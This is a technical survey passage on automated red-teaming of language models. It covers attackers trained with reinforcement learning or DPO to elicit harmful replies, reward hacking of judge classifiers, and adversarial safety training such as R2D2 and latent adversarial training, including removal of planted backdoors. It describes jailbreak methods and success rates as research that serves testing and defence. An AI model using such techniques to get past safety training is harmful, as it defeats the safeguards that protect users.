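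## Attackers rewarded by a harm classifier

When Jones and colleagues ran a search without specifying the output in advance, it found harmless text that neural classifiers scored as toxic. Other researchers have still used scores from such classifiers to train attackers, which are language models that write prompts. Reinforcement learning makes an attacker more likely to write prompts that lead to high-scoring responses. The objective doesn't restrict the wording of the response, and in the earliest experiments it didn't restrict the subject either.

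### Questions for a chatbot

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) attacked a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. They also used Gopher to write the questions. A smaller version of Gopher, fine-tuned on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, estimated the probability $r$ that each reply was offensive.

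Before any reinforcement learning, they had Gopher continue a list of questions to ask someone. It wrote 500,000 different questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. They then fine-tuned the attacker on questions that had worked and trained it further with the reward

$$-\log(1 - r)$$

This reward is 0.69 when the classifier is 50% sure that a reply is offensive, 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. To keep the attacker from settling on one question, the training loss included a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model:

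$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the attacker's probabilities $p$ have moved from their starting values $p_0$.

With $\alpha = 0.3$, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned to repeatedly ask what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the questions were about as varied and as provocative as those of paid human testers. Li and colleagues' investigators collapsed similarly, by learning to repeat the target string, so mode collapse can happen under both target-specified and target-free objectives.

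Most of the failures that nobody had listed came from the half-million questions written before reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues identified the 100 noun phrases most closely associated with offensive replies, and 37 of them did not occur in the human testers' conversations. One recurring failure was a joke about dyslexic people, which they traced to 546 copies in Gopher's training data.

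"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" also used other checks to find different kinds of harm. It found 1,709 replies that leaked training data by repeating 13 consecutive words from it. When the chatbot was given generated questions asking for phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained one, and the chatbot sometimes gave a real hospital's or person's number as its own. The paper also used Gopher to list groups of people and compared how offensively the chatbot talked about each. The chatbot was more often offensive about white men than about Jains or Sufi Muslims, a difference that a test limited to minority groups would have missed.

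A quoted poem or a phone number is not offensive in itself, so an attacker trained only on the offensiveness classifier's score would not have been rewarded for finding either.

### Bonuses for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, give two reasons for the collapse. Reinforcement learning tends to make an attacker more and more certain of the prompts that already work, and nothing in the reward encourages it to try new ones. They added a term for each problem:

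$$R(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z) + \lambda_1 B_{\text{words}}(x) + \lambda_2 B_{\text{meaning}}(x)$$

Here $R(y)$ is the toxicity score of the response, $\pi$ is the attacker and $z$ is the text it starts from. The term with $\lambda_E$ is an entropy bonus, much like the one in Li and colleagues' objective. The last two terms reward novelty:

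$$B_{\text{words}}(x) = -\sum_{n} \text{SelfBLEU}(x, n), \qquad B_{\text{meaning}}(x) = -\sum_{x'} \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big)$$

SelfBLEU measures how many sequences of $n$ words a prompt shares with earlier prompts. The function $\phi$ turns a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The sum runs over all earlier prompts $x'$.

The attacker was a 137-million-parameter GPT-2. Against another GPT-2, the new terms made the prompts more varied without reducing the share of toxic responses. Against two models trained to follow instructions, they also increased the share of toxic responses, which Hong and colleagues attribute to better exploration.

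Sampling from the attacker at a higher temperature increased variety, but not nearly as much as the novelty bonuses did. The entropy bonus by itself had only a slight effect. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) had rewarded the attacker when the attacked model's responses differed from one another, and reported that training collapsed without this reward. In Hong and colleagues' comparison, however, it left the prompts less varied than the novelty bonuses did. An attacker can earn a reward for varied responses while reusing prompts it has already tried.

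The bonus for meaning has a weakness that follows from its formula. If every embedding has length 1, the sum over $N$ earlier prompts simplifies to

$$\sum_{x'} \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big) = N\, \phi(x) \cdot \bar{\phi}$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average of the earlier embeddings. The bonus therefore depends only on how far a prompt is from the average. An attacker can find one unusual prompt and repeat it for a while before the average moves enough to matter. This may be part of the reason for a problem that *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports, in which rewards for semantic novelty encourage variety at first but work less well as training continues.

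### A separate reward for each goal

Novelty bonuses reward a prompt for being different, regardless of its subject. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) chose the subjects first. They had a language model produce a long list of goals, either from a few examples or by converting requests that human testers had written. Each goal came with an instruction for the attacker and a criterion for success.

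A second language model then answered a yes-or-no question about whether the response met the criterion. For unsafe content, the reward averaged its probability of "yes" with a score $M$ from OpenAI's general moderation classifier:

$$R = 0.5\,P(\text{yes} \mid y) + 0.5\,M(y)$$

If a response is clearly harmful but about something else, so that the two scores are 0.1 and 0.9, the reward is 0.5, compared with 0.9 for a response that scores 0.9 on both. An attacker that keeps eliciting responses on one subject loses much of its reward whenever the goal is different.

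For prompt injection, only the first score counted. The goals could be harmless, such as getting the model to urge the user to exercise daily, so a harm classifier would not show whether the attack had worked.

Beutel and colleagues found that the attacker often relied on a few tactics even when it was given many goals. They therefore let it make several attempts at each goal, showed it the earlier ones, and rewarded a new attempt for being successful and different from those. Their measure of difference focused on style and tactics, since the goal already determined the subject. They report that the resulting attacks were highly effective and considerably more varied than those of earlier general methods.

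In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) wanted an attacker that could also handle goals it had not trained on. They took the goals from garak, an open-source testing tool with a detector for each kind of failure. Most of the 15 training goals were to elicit insults, slurs and other toxic content. Most of the six held-out goals involved code, such as malware or programs that import nonexistent packages.

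A large language model wrote five yes-or-no questions for each training goal, and a judge used them to decide whether an attack had succeeded. The best-performing reward scheme gave 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for output without a properly formatted attack. The success rate of the attacker, Qwen3-8B, rose from 33.9% to 85% on the training goals. On the held-out goals it rose from 20.9% to 29.4%, and a version trained against a different model reached 37.8%. Garak's detectors measured success on the held-out goals, so the smaller gain reflects the different test as well as the unfamiliar goals.

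In earlier experiments, Padmakumar and colleagues trained each attacker on one goal and used that goal's garak detector as the reward. They saw more reward hacking than in their later experiments, which used many goals and rubrics. The malware detector checks only whether a response contains code, so the attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script for security purposes. Attackers also copied an example attack from their own instructions when they were not penalised for it. In the later experiments, they found no significant reward hacking, and the attacks were more complex. Because they changed both the number of goals and the type of judge, it is unclear which made the difference.

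### Training on a judge's preferences

Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) introduced Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO) in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*. IHO learns from comparisons between prompts. Its attacker is a diffusion language model, which starts with 32 blank tokens and gradually fills them in using the text on both sides of each one, whereas most language models write from left to right.

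IHO builds on an existing attack called Inpainting, which gives an untrained diffusion model an affirmative response and has it fill in a prompt that could have led to it. A fixed opening therefore still helps to generate the first prompts, much like the seed in Geisler and colleagues' method. The training objective does not reward that opening, however. It is the average harmfulness score $h$ over a set of requests $b$:

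$$\max_A \; \mathbb{E}_b\, \mathbb{E}_{p \sim A(\cdot \mid b)}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid p)}\big[h(b, y)\big]$$

For each request, the attacker $A$ writes a prompt $p$, and the attacked model gives a response $y$. IHO approaches this objective indirectly, by repeating three steps for six cycles:

1. The attacker writes 15,360 prompts for 60 harmful requests, or about 256 per request, and StrongREJECT scores the responses.
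2. For each request, the program pairs the top 3% of prompts with the same number from the bottom. A prompt must score at least 0.35 to be in the top group, so a request may have few pairs or none.
3. DPO, which Li and colleagues also used, trains the attacker to prefer the better prompt $p^+$ in each pair to the worse prompt $p^-$.

The loss in the third step is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(p^+)}{\pi_0(p^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(p^-)}{\pi_0(p^-)}\right]\right)$$

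where $\pi_0$ is the attacker before training, $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss holds the attacker to that starting point, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the better prompt gains more probability than the worse one. This needs no access to the attacked model's weights, so IHO also works on commercial models behind a filter.

The table gives success rates on 40 requests that the attacker had not trained on, with 512 attempts at each. A request counts as a success if any response scores above 0.8.

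| Attacked model | StrongREJECT: Inpainting | StrongREJECT: IHO | HarmBench's judge: Inpainting | HarmBench's judge: IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 97% | 95% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50% | 80% | 88% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 25% | 72% | 50% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B, latent adversarial training | 23% | 45% | 33% | 53% |

With StrongREJECT as the judge, GCG never succeeded against the model with circuit breakers, and Jailbreak-R1, an earlier attacker trained with reinforcement learning, succeeded on 17% of requests. Limbach and colleagues also attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model with a content filter. With 128 attempts per request, IHO succeeded on 85% of requests, compared with 27.5% for Inpainting and 22.5% for Jailbreak-R1. An IHO attacker trained against Qwen2.5 32B succeeded on 92.5%, perhaps because it had more successes to learn from against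 a less robust model.

### How judge error enters

These results depend on a judge in both training and measurement. During training, the attacker is rewarded whenever the judge mistakes a harmless response for a harmful one, which pushes it to elicit more such responses.

Meta had reported that Llama 2 7B produced no toxic responses on a standard test, but Hong and colleagues' curiosity-driven attacker found 196 prompts that a classifier scored as eliciting them. In one published example, the model says the questioner cannot become a doctor because it is itself a language model. The classifier gave this reply a 94% probability of being toxic. In another, which scored 51%, the model declines to answer a question about college football because it says college football is not a real activity. These replies are odd but hardly toxic, so 196 is probably an overcount. A novelty bonus does not stop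 the attacker from exploiting a classifier's mistake, because the attacker can find many different ways to trigger it.

More attempts make the problem worse because false successes accumulate along with real ones. With 512 attempts, a judge that wrongly accepts 0.1% of harmless responses produces a false success on 40% of requests. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% does so on over 99% of requests, so the attack success rate mostly measures the judge's mistakes.

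Limbach and colleagues measured the effect on the model with circuit breakers by having a person label all 65 of Inpainting's responses that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.8. The attack's success rate was 36.7% based on StrongREJECT's scores but 11.7% based on the human labels. Inpainting had not trained on StrongREJECT's scores, so an attack can produce many false positives simply by sampling many responses from a model that behaves unusually.

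A second judge can show how much of an improvement is specific to the judge used in training. In the table above, the attack success rate on the model with circuit breakers nearly tripled after training when measured by StrongREJECT, but rose by only ten percentage points when measured by HarmBench's judge. The two judges' results were much closer on the model with latent adversarial training. But a second judge is only a partial safeguard, since two judges can make the same mistake.

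Human checks are more direct, but people cannot label everything. Limbach and colleagues labelled up to 100 accepted responses for each combination of attack and attacked model, then estimated the share $\hat{p}$ that was truly harmful. A request with $k$ accepted responses then counts as

$$1 - (1-\hat{p})^k$$

of a success, and the corrected success rate is the average of these values over all the requests. If $\hat{p}$ is 0.3, a request with one accepted response counts as 0.3 of a success and a request with ten counts as 0.97. This treats the judge's errors as independent. If it made the same mistake on all ten responses, the request should count as zero. After the correction, IHO still did considerably better than Inpainting, including on GLM-5.3-Flash, though one person did all the labelling.

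Limbach and colleagues also used a higher cutoff than usual, following *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which found that a higher cutoff reduces false positives. On the 60 training requests, raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered IHO's success rate on the model with circuit breakers from 100% to 62%, and Inpainting's from 83% to 32%.

The choice of judge also affects which responses count as successful attacks. They found that the safety classifier AEGIS counted empty responses as successes, and that Llama Guard 3 and 4 gave high scores to the toxic gibberish that circuit breakers can produce. They chose StrongREJECT partly because it gives such responses a low score.

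Even an accurate judge can lead an attacker away from the most serious harms. When Limbach and colleagues used their method to train a conventional left-to-right attacker against the model with circuit breakers, the average harmfulness score on held-out requests rose from 0.014 to 0.046, but the success rate fell. They suspect that the attacker had learned to ask for milder things, which often produced a little harm but rarely enough to pass the threshold for success.

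A judge's false negatives are harder to notice than its false positives. A harmful response that the judge misses earns no reward, so training discourages the attacker from producing more like it. Padmakumar and colleagues read through the malware attacks that garak had marked as failed and found that many of the responses did contain code. The detector had trouble with Python and did not cover some other languages, including PowerShell. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold to catch more harmful responses, though this also produces more false positives. It can help with borderline cases, but not with a kind of harm that the judge does not recognise. Limbach and colleagues labelled only the responses that the judge accepted, which cannot reveal the harmful ones it missed.

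### Coverage and variety

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, tried to measure directly how much an attacker finds. They object to fixed lists of harmful requests because no list can include every risk, and because a developer can train a model to refuse the listed requests without making it safer in general. They define harm by policy instead, using the 14 categories of Meta's Llama Guard classifier, such as violent crimes or privacy violations. Any response that violates the policy counts, whatever the request. Their measure of coverage is

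$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{PL}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\big[x_{p,l} > N\big]$$

where $P$ is the number of policies, $L$ is the number of languages, and $x_{p,l}$ is the number of distinct prompts that succeed within a fixed budget. The bracket counts as 1 if that number is above the threshold $N$ and as 0 otherwise. They set the threshold at 10% of attempts, so coverage measures how easily the attacker finds failures under each policy. An attacker that found 500 distinct failures in 10,000 attempts would get no credit for that policy.

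A separate diversity score counts the topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy, grouped by meaning. Grouping by meaning is useful because two prompts can share almost no words and still be requests for the same thing.

The attacker, Gemma 3 27B, wrote 20,000 English prompts per policy, and the attacked model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered each one five times. A prompt succeeded only if Llama Guard 3 classified all five responses as unsafe. Hu and colleagues then trained the attacker with DPO on its own successes and failures, using 2,000 pairs per policy. In some versions, they started with a larger pool of pairs and repeatedly removed one of the two most similar prompts until 2,000 remained.

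| Attacker | Coverage | Average success rate | Topics per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 21.1% | 196.1 |
| Untrained, with instructions to avoid an earlier topic | 57.1% | 16.3% | 225.3 |
| Trained on 2,000 random pairs | 92.9% | 56.2% | 181.9 |
| Trained on 2,000 pairs selected from 3,000 | 92.9% | 54.9% | 216.1 |
| Trained on 2,000 pairs selected from 5,000 | 85.9% | 52.5% | 346.4 |

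Ordinary training more than doubled the attacker's success rate but reduced the number of topics its successes covered. The true reduction may have been larger, because the untrained attacker had fewer successes to count under the hardest policies. Removing near-duplicates from the larger pool almost doubled the number of topics and lowered the success rate by less than four percentage points. The objective and the amount of training data stayed the same, so the difference came from which successes the attacker learned from.

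The training also helped with unfamiliar kinds of harm. Hu and colleagues trained the attacker on only the nine policies that it had covered before training, and it then covered four of the other five. Its success on those new policies declined with more than 3,000 examples per policy, apparently because it had become too specialised. Llama Guard 3 both selected the training examples and measured the results, so these figures could include false positives like those that Limbach and colleagues observed.

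Padmakumar and colleagues also found that the untrained model's successful attacks were, on average, slightly more varied than those of the best attackers trained with reinforcement learning. Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones tended to produce more varied attacks, which suggests that success and variety need not conflict. Much of the variety probably came from the instructions, which gave the attacker a different example of the goal and a different disguise each time.

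They then added a reward for differing from a fixed set of attacks by the untrained model. This improved both variety and success on the held-out goals in one run, but training collapsed in another that used the settings that had previously worked best. They weighted the two rewards equally and think more tuning might help. The fixed set may also be a weakness, since an attacker can differ from it and still repeat itself.

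Another way to encourage variety is to train the attacker as a GFlowNet, which proposes prompts with probability proportional to their reward. A prompt with half the reward of another should still appear half as often. *DiveR-CT* argues that this does not encourage the attacker to look for new kinds of prompt. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) continues the GFlowNet approach and, like Hu and colleagues, counts distinct clusters of successful attacks separately from the success rate.

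A harm score rewards the thousandth question about invisibility as much as the first, so an attacker with one reliable question has no incentive to look for another. Removing the target string lets an attacker find more kinds of failure but does not by itself encourage variety. In these experiments, that encouragement had to come from an additional reward or from the goals and examples the researchers chose.

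## Safety training on attacks with and without a chosen harmful answer

Training a model on GCG's prompts should make it resist GCG, but it is less obvious whether the model will also resist attacks that choose prompts differently. Mazeika and colleagues tested this in 2024 with their training method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2).

### Training on GCG's prompts

The main obstacle was time. GCG needed about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, to find one prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters. The model also changes at every training step, so old prompts go out of date. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 prompts, each with its own target string, and goes on improving them as the model changes. At each of 500 training steps, the program:

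1. draws eight prompts from the pool;
2. runs five steps of GCG on each of them against the current model;
3. updates the model to refuse the new versions.

After every 50 updates, the program resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. Training took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Finding eight prompts from scratch at every step would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours. Reusing the pool saves compute but weakens the attack. Even a prompt that the program never resets gets only about 110 steps of GCG during training, compared with the 500 that Zou and colleagues used in their main experiments.

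The training loss has three parts. Two of them use the current prompt $x$, its target string $y^*$ and a fixed refusal $y^+$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - P(y^* \mid x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log P(y^+ \mid x)$$

The third part trains the model on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful.

The "away" loss is the direct opposite of GCG's objective. It is about 0.92 when the target string has a probability of 60% and 0.02 when the probability is 2%, but it does not penalize harmful answers that are worded differently. The "toward" loss makes those answers less likely too, because a model that almost always gives the fixed refusal has little probability left for anything else. On the prompts in the pool, the model therefore learns to avoid harmful answers however they are worded. The target string mainly affects which prompts enter the pool, since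 GCG keeps only changes that make the string more likely.

### R2D2 against other attacks

Mazeika and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, a model without safety training. They compared the resulting model with Zephyr 7B, which other developers made from Mistral 7B without training it to avoid harmful answers. The table also includes Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained using several rounds of manual red-teaming. The figures are attack success rates on HarmBench's 400 text requests.

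| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5% | 5.5% | 15.3% |
| Plain request | 65.8% | 14.2% | 0.8% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Stochastic Few-Shot | 62.0% | 43.5% | 4.3% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

In PAIR, one language model writes a prompt and revises it based on the attacked model's response. TAP does the same but explores several revisions at once in a branching tree. An evaluator guides both searches, so neither ranks prompts by the probability of a target string.

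R2D2 nearly eliminated GCG's successes but lowered TAP's success rate by only about six percentage points. The contrast was sharper on the 200 requests that needed no additional context and did not ask for copyrighted text, where GCG never succeeded and TAP succeeded on 76.5%. The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of two models. The R2D2 model is about six times as robust as Llama 2 7B against GCG, but TAP succeeds more than six times as often against the R2D2 model.

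The result for Stochastic Few-Shot suggests that this gap has a second cause besides the target string. This attack has a language model write new prompts based on earlier ones, and HarmBench's version tries to raise the probability of a target string, as GCG does. It still succeeded against R2D2 43.5% of the time. Its prompts are ordinary language, whereas GCG and AutoPrompt usually produce jumbles of tokens. R2D2 may therefore have learned to refuse prompts that look like GCG's, whatever the search's objective. Mazeika and colleagues observe that R2D2's training method helped least against attacks unlike GCG, and they suggest training on several kinds of attack.

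### Attacking the activations

Adding more attacks makes training slower, and there is always another kind of prompt to add. Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches over the model's activations instead of prompts, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes.

The model consists of early layers $f$, which turn the prompt $x$ into activations $f(x)$, and later layers $g$, which turn the activations into a response. The adversary adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the activations, so the later layers receive $f(x) + \delta$. A limit $\epsilon$ on the size of $\delta$ stops the adversary from replacing the activations entirely. Activations are continuous, so projected gradient descent can adjust them directly, without testing thousands of token swaps.

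Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used an adversary that has no harmful answer in mind. With the usual loss for a language model, their objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \; -\log P_\theta(y_i^+ \mid x_i, \delta_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $y_i^+$ is the desired answer to prompt $x_i$. The inner step looks for the perturbation that makes the desired answer least likely. The outer step changes the weights to make that answer likely again while the perturbation is still in place.

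This training needs only prompts and good answers. The developer need not know what the model might say instead, because the loss rises by the same amount whatever replaces the desired answer. Nor does the developer need a prompt that causes the failure. Casper and colleagues hypothesise that a failure can be hard to reach through the prompt but easy to reach through the activations, which represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form. They perturb the activations to prepare the model for inputs nobody has thought of, and do not assume that a real attacker could alter the activations directly.

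Some perturbed activations may not correspond to any possible prompt, so the model can spend part of its training on states that never occur in use. Casper and colleagues also see an advantage in this loose match to real prompts, since it could compensate for the failures that developers miss.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) was tested on image and text classifiers and on a language model. Each model was first implanted with trojans, which are unwanted responses to a hidden trigger, and then trained on clean data. On images, LAT improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for 18 kinds of attack absent from training and for trojans triggered by a small patch in the picture. The advantage was only 1.5% for trojans triggered by natural features of a picture, and about 1% for the text classifier.

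Training a model on one set of attacks can make it more vulnerable to others. Most versions of the image classifier that had gone through ordinary adversarial training were more vulnerable to the new attacks than before. With certain settings, both ordinary and latent adversarial training made Llama 2 7B more susceptible to its trojans when the training data did not contain the triggers.

### Adding a harmful answer to aim at

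In free text, an adversary that only lowers the probability of the right answer may end up producing nonsense. Suppose a model would normally refuse a harmful request, and the adversary is choosing between two perturbations with these made-up effects:

| Effect of the perturbation | Probability of the refusal | Probability of a particular harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambles the response | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
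| Makes the model comply | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The loss on the refusal is 4.6 with the scrambling perturbation and 3.0 with the one that produces compliance. The adversary therefore picks the scrambling perturbation, and the model learns to refuse in a state that would otherwise have produced gibberish.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a harmful answer $y^*$ to aim at. In its basic form, this targeted adversary solves

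$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \; -\log P(y^* \mid x, \delta)$$

In the example, this loss is 9.2 for the scrambling perturbation and 1.6 for compliance, so the adversary makes the opposite choice. For their jailbreak experiments, they added a second term that also pushes the model away from the refusal:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(y^* \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - P(y^+ \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

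The model then trains on the same loss with the two answers exchanged:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = -\log P(y^+ \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - P(y^* \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

These are R2D2's "toward" and "away" losses, with a perturbation instead of GCG's suffix. A separate loss on harmless conversations preserves the model's general abilities.

The targeted adversary needs a harmful answer for every request, while the untargeted one does not. Sheshadri and colleagues had Mistral 7B write harmful requests based on examples from AdvBench, Zephyr 7B answer them, and Llama 2 7B refuse them. The target string is a complete answer, whereas GCG uses an opening phrase. Zou and colleagues had decided against complete answers partly because each fits only one request, but that isn't a problem here because every training example gets its own perturbation.

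All the harmful answers came from one model, which may limit what the adversary elicits. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues more broadly that existing LAT methods train on adversarial examples that cover a narrow range of behaviours.

Safety training that targets harmful answers can work even when the prompt that triggers them is unknown. Sheshadri and colleagues showed this on five models in which other researchers had hidden backdoors, also called trojans. A secret phrase in the prompt made these models give harmful responses. The training used a separate collection of harmful text, without the secret phrase or the responses it produced. A reward model scored the responses, giving safer ones higher scores. On one of the five models, the average score with the secret phrase present was −12.1 before training, −12.7 after ordinary preference training with DPO, and 1.6 after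 DPO with targeted LAT. Targeted LAT also raised the scores of the other four models, and it did better than DPO alone on all five.

### Results on Llama 2 and the cost of training

Sheshadri and colleagues compared several ways of training Llama 2 7B to resist jailbreaks. Refusal training uses the "toward" and "away" losses with no adversary. Embedding-space training adds an adversary that perturbs the numerical representations of the prompt's tokens before the model's first layer. The full method adds targeted perturbations at four deeper layers. They measured attack success with a grader based on StrongREJECT and averaged the figures over three training runs.

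| | Original | Refusal training | R2D2 | Embedding-space training | Embedding-space training and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 17.7% | 12.2% | 6.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 27.7% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| GCG | 16.8% | 21.0% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Many-shot prompt with GCG | 20.8% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmless requests answered | 97.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 96.2% |
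| MT-Bench, a test of conversation | 0.633 | 0.632 | 0.569 | 0.622 | 0.586 |
| Relative computation | none | 1 | 6,558 | 9 | 9 |

A many-shot prompt contains a long series of examples in which a model complies with harmful requests.

R2D2 and targeted LAT train on nearly the same loss, and both fix a harmful string in advance, but LAT did better against PAIR. A defence trained with a fixed string can therefore still work against attacks that don't use one. R2D2 also did much better here than in HarmBench, cutting PAIR's success rate by more than half. Llama 2 could already refuse ordinary harmful prompts, whereas the Mistral model in the HarmBench experiment had to learn refusal largely from GCG's prompts.

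Most of the improvement over R2D2 on PAIR came from the embedding-space adversary, which also targets harmful answers. Adding the deeper perturbations lowered PAIR's success rate from 3.0% to 2.5%, well within the variation between runs, though the reduction against GCG was clearer. With HarmBench's classifier as the judge, the deeper perturbations lowered PAIR's rate more, from 17.7% to 5.0%.

The full method lowered the MT-Bench score from 0.633 to 0.586, although R2D2 lowered it further. But the model answered more of the harmless requests than it did after refusal training alone. Those requests resembled the harmful ones in style, so they tested over-refusal directly, though only roughly, because the researchers detected refusals by matching stock phrases.

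LAT needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2, and about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. GPU-hours are a better measure of the compute needed in practice because, unlike the number of passes, they account for a GPU's ability to process many prompts at once, which GCG uses whenever it compares hundreds of token swaps.

### Targeted and untargeted training compared

In an appendix, Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted adversaries on Llama 3 8B. Both versions used the same general method and nine times as much computation as refusal training. They describe the untargeted adversary as, unlike the targeted one, only steering the model away from refusing and not towards a harmful answer.

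| | Original | Refusal training | Untargeted LAT | Targeted LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 37.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot prompt with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MMLU, a test of knowledge | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.636 | 0.613 |

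They conclude that untargeted training gave comparable or slightly worse robustness in most cases and did much worse against prefilling and GCG, which is a fairly generous reading. The two versions were close only against plain requests, AutoPrompt and many-shot prompts, which almost never succeeded after either kind of training. PAIR succeeded three times as often after untargeted training as after targeted training, and slightly more often than against the original model. Untargeted training was also worse than plain refusal training against prefilling and GCG, so the adversary seems to have undone some of the benefit of the refusal examples.

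The "away" loss offers a partial explanation. When the harmful answer has probability $p$, the strength with which this loss pushes down the answer's log-probability is

$$\frac{d}{d \log p}\big[-\log(1-p)\big] = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the made-up example above, this is 0.25 under the perturbation that makes the model comply and 0.0001 under the one that scrambles its response. A model that rarely comes close to giving the harmful answer during training gets little training in rejecting it. Prefilling puts the model in that unfamiliar situation by starting the harmful answer for it. This does not explain why the untargeted version did worse than refusal training, which involved no perturbations.

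Untargeted training did have one advantage in that it barely changed the model's MMLU score, while targeted training lowered it by 2.5 percentage points. Training against a stronger adversary may change the model more, including in ways that reduce its knowledge.

The comparison covers only one attacked model, and the grader's errors add to the uncertainty. After reading responses by hand, Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the attacks the grader counted as successes were failures. The true success rates may therefore be lower than those in the tables, and small differences between low rates are weak evidence. The gap on prefilling would remain even if the grader made many errors. If half of the successes after untargeted training were false and all of those after targeted training were real, the rates would still be about 19% and 7%.

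HarmBench's classifier counted attacks as successful much more often than the StrongREJECT grader did. On the original Llama 3, PAIR's success rate was 54.0% under the classifier and 8.9% under the grader. After targeted training, the rates were 9.3% and 3.3%, a large improvement by either measure. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the trained Llama 3 by hand, for instance by presenting a harmful request as a question about history.

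### How training can hide failures from a later test

Developers often use GCG to test whether safety training worked. The test can mislead them if the training targeted the same phrase that GCG tries to elicit. R2D2's "away" loss explicitly lowers the probability of GCG's target strings. When Mazeika and colleagues ran GCG against the trained model, the search could not reach a low loss. A model that had become safe would produce this result, but so would one that had mainly learned to avoid those strings.

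Plain requests succeeded against the R2D2 model 14.2% of the time, while GCG succeeded only 5.5% of the time. On the 100 requests that came with a passage of context, the rates were 48% and 21%. GCG adds a suffix to the same request, so the suffix made the model less likely to comply. The model may have learned to treat a strange suffix as a sign that it should refuse. Developers who tested it only with GCG would have underestimated how often it complied with plain requests.

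In measurements from 2025, several safety-trained models gave very low probabilities to openings such as "Sure, here", even when the request was harmless and the model went on to answer it. A low probability for the phrase on a harmful request therefore does not necessarily mean that the model is refusing.

The effect on GCG's loss is easy to work out. If refusals never begin with the phrase, then

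$$-\log P(y^* \mid x) = -\log P(\text{comply} \mid x) - \log P(y^* \mid x, \text{comply})$$

The first term on the right measures how readily the model complies, and the second measures how often it uses the phrase when it does. Suppose a model uses the phrase in one compliant answer out of a million. A prompt that makes it comply every time still has a loss of 13.8, which looks like a failed attack. Raising the chance of compliance from 1% to 100% lowers the loss by 4.6, while raising the phrase's share of compliant answers from one in a million to 1% lowers it by 9.2 without making the model any more harmful. The search can therefore easily spend most of its steps making the phrase more likely.

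Zhu and colleagues found a milder mismatch on Llama 3, which came from the model's ordinary style. Here, the defence may be the cause. Harmful answers in safety-training data often open with an affirmative phrase, so a loss that makes the whole answer less likely also makes that opening less likely.

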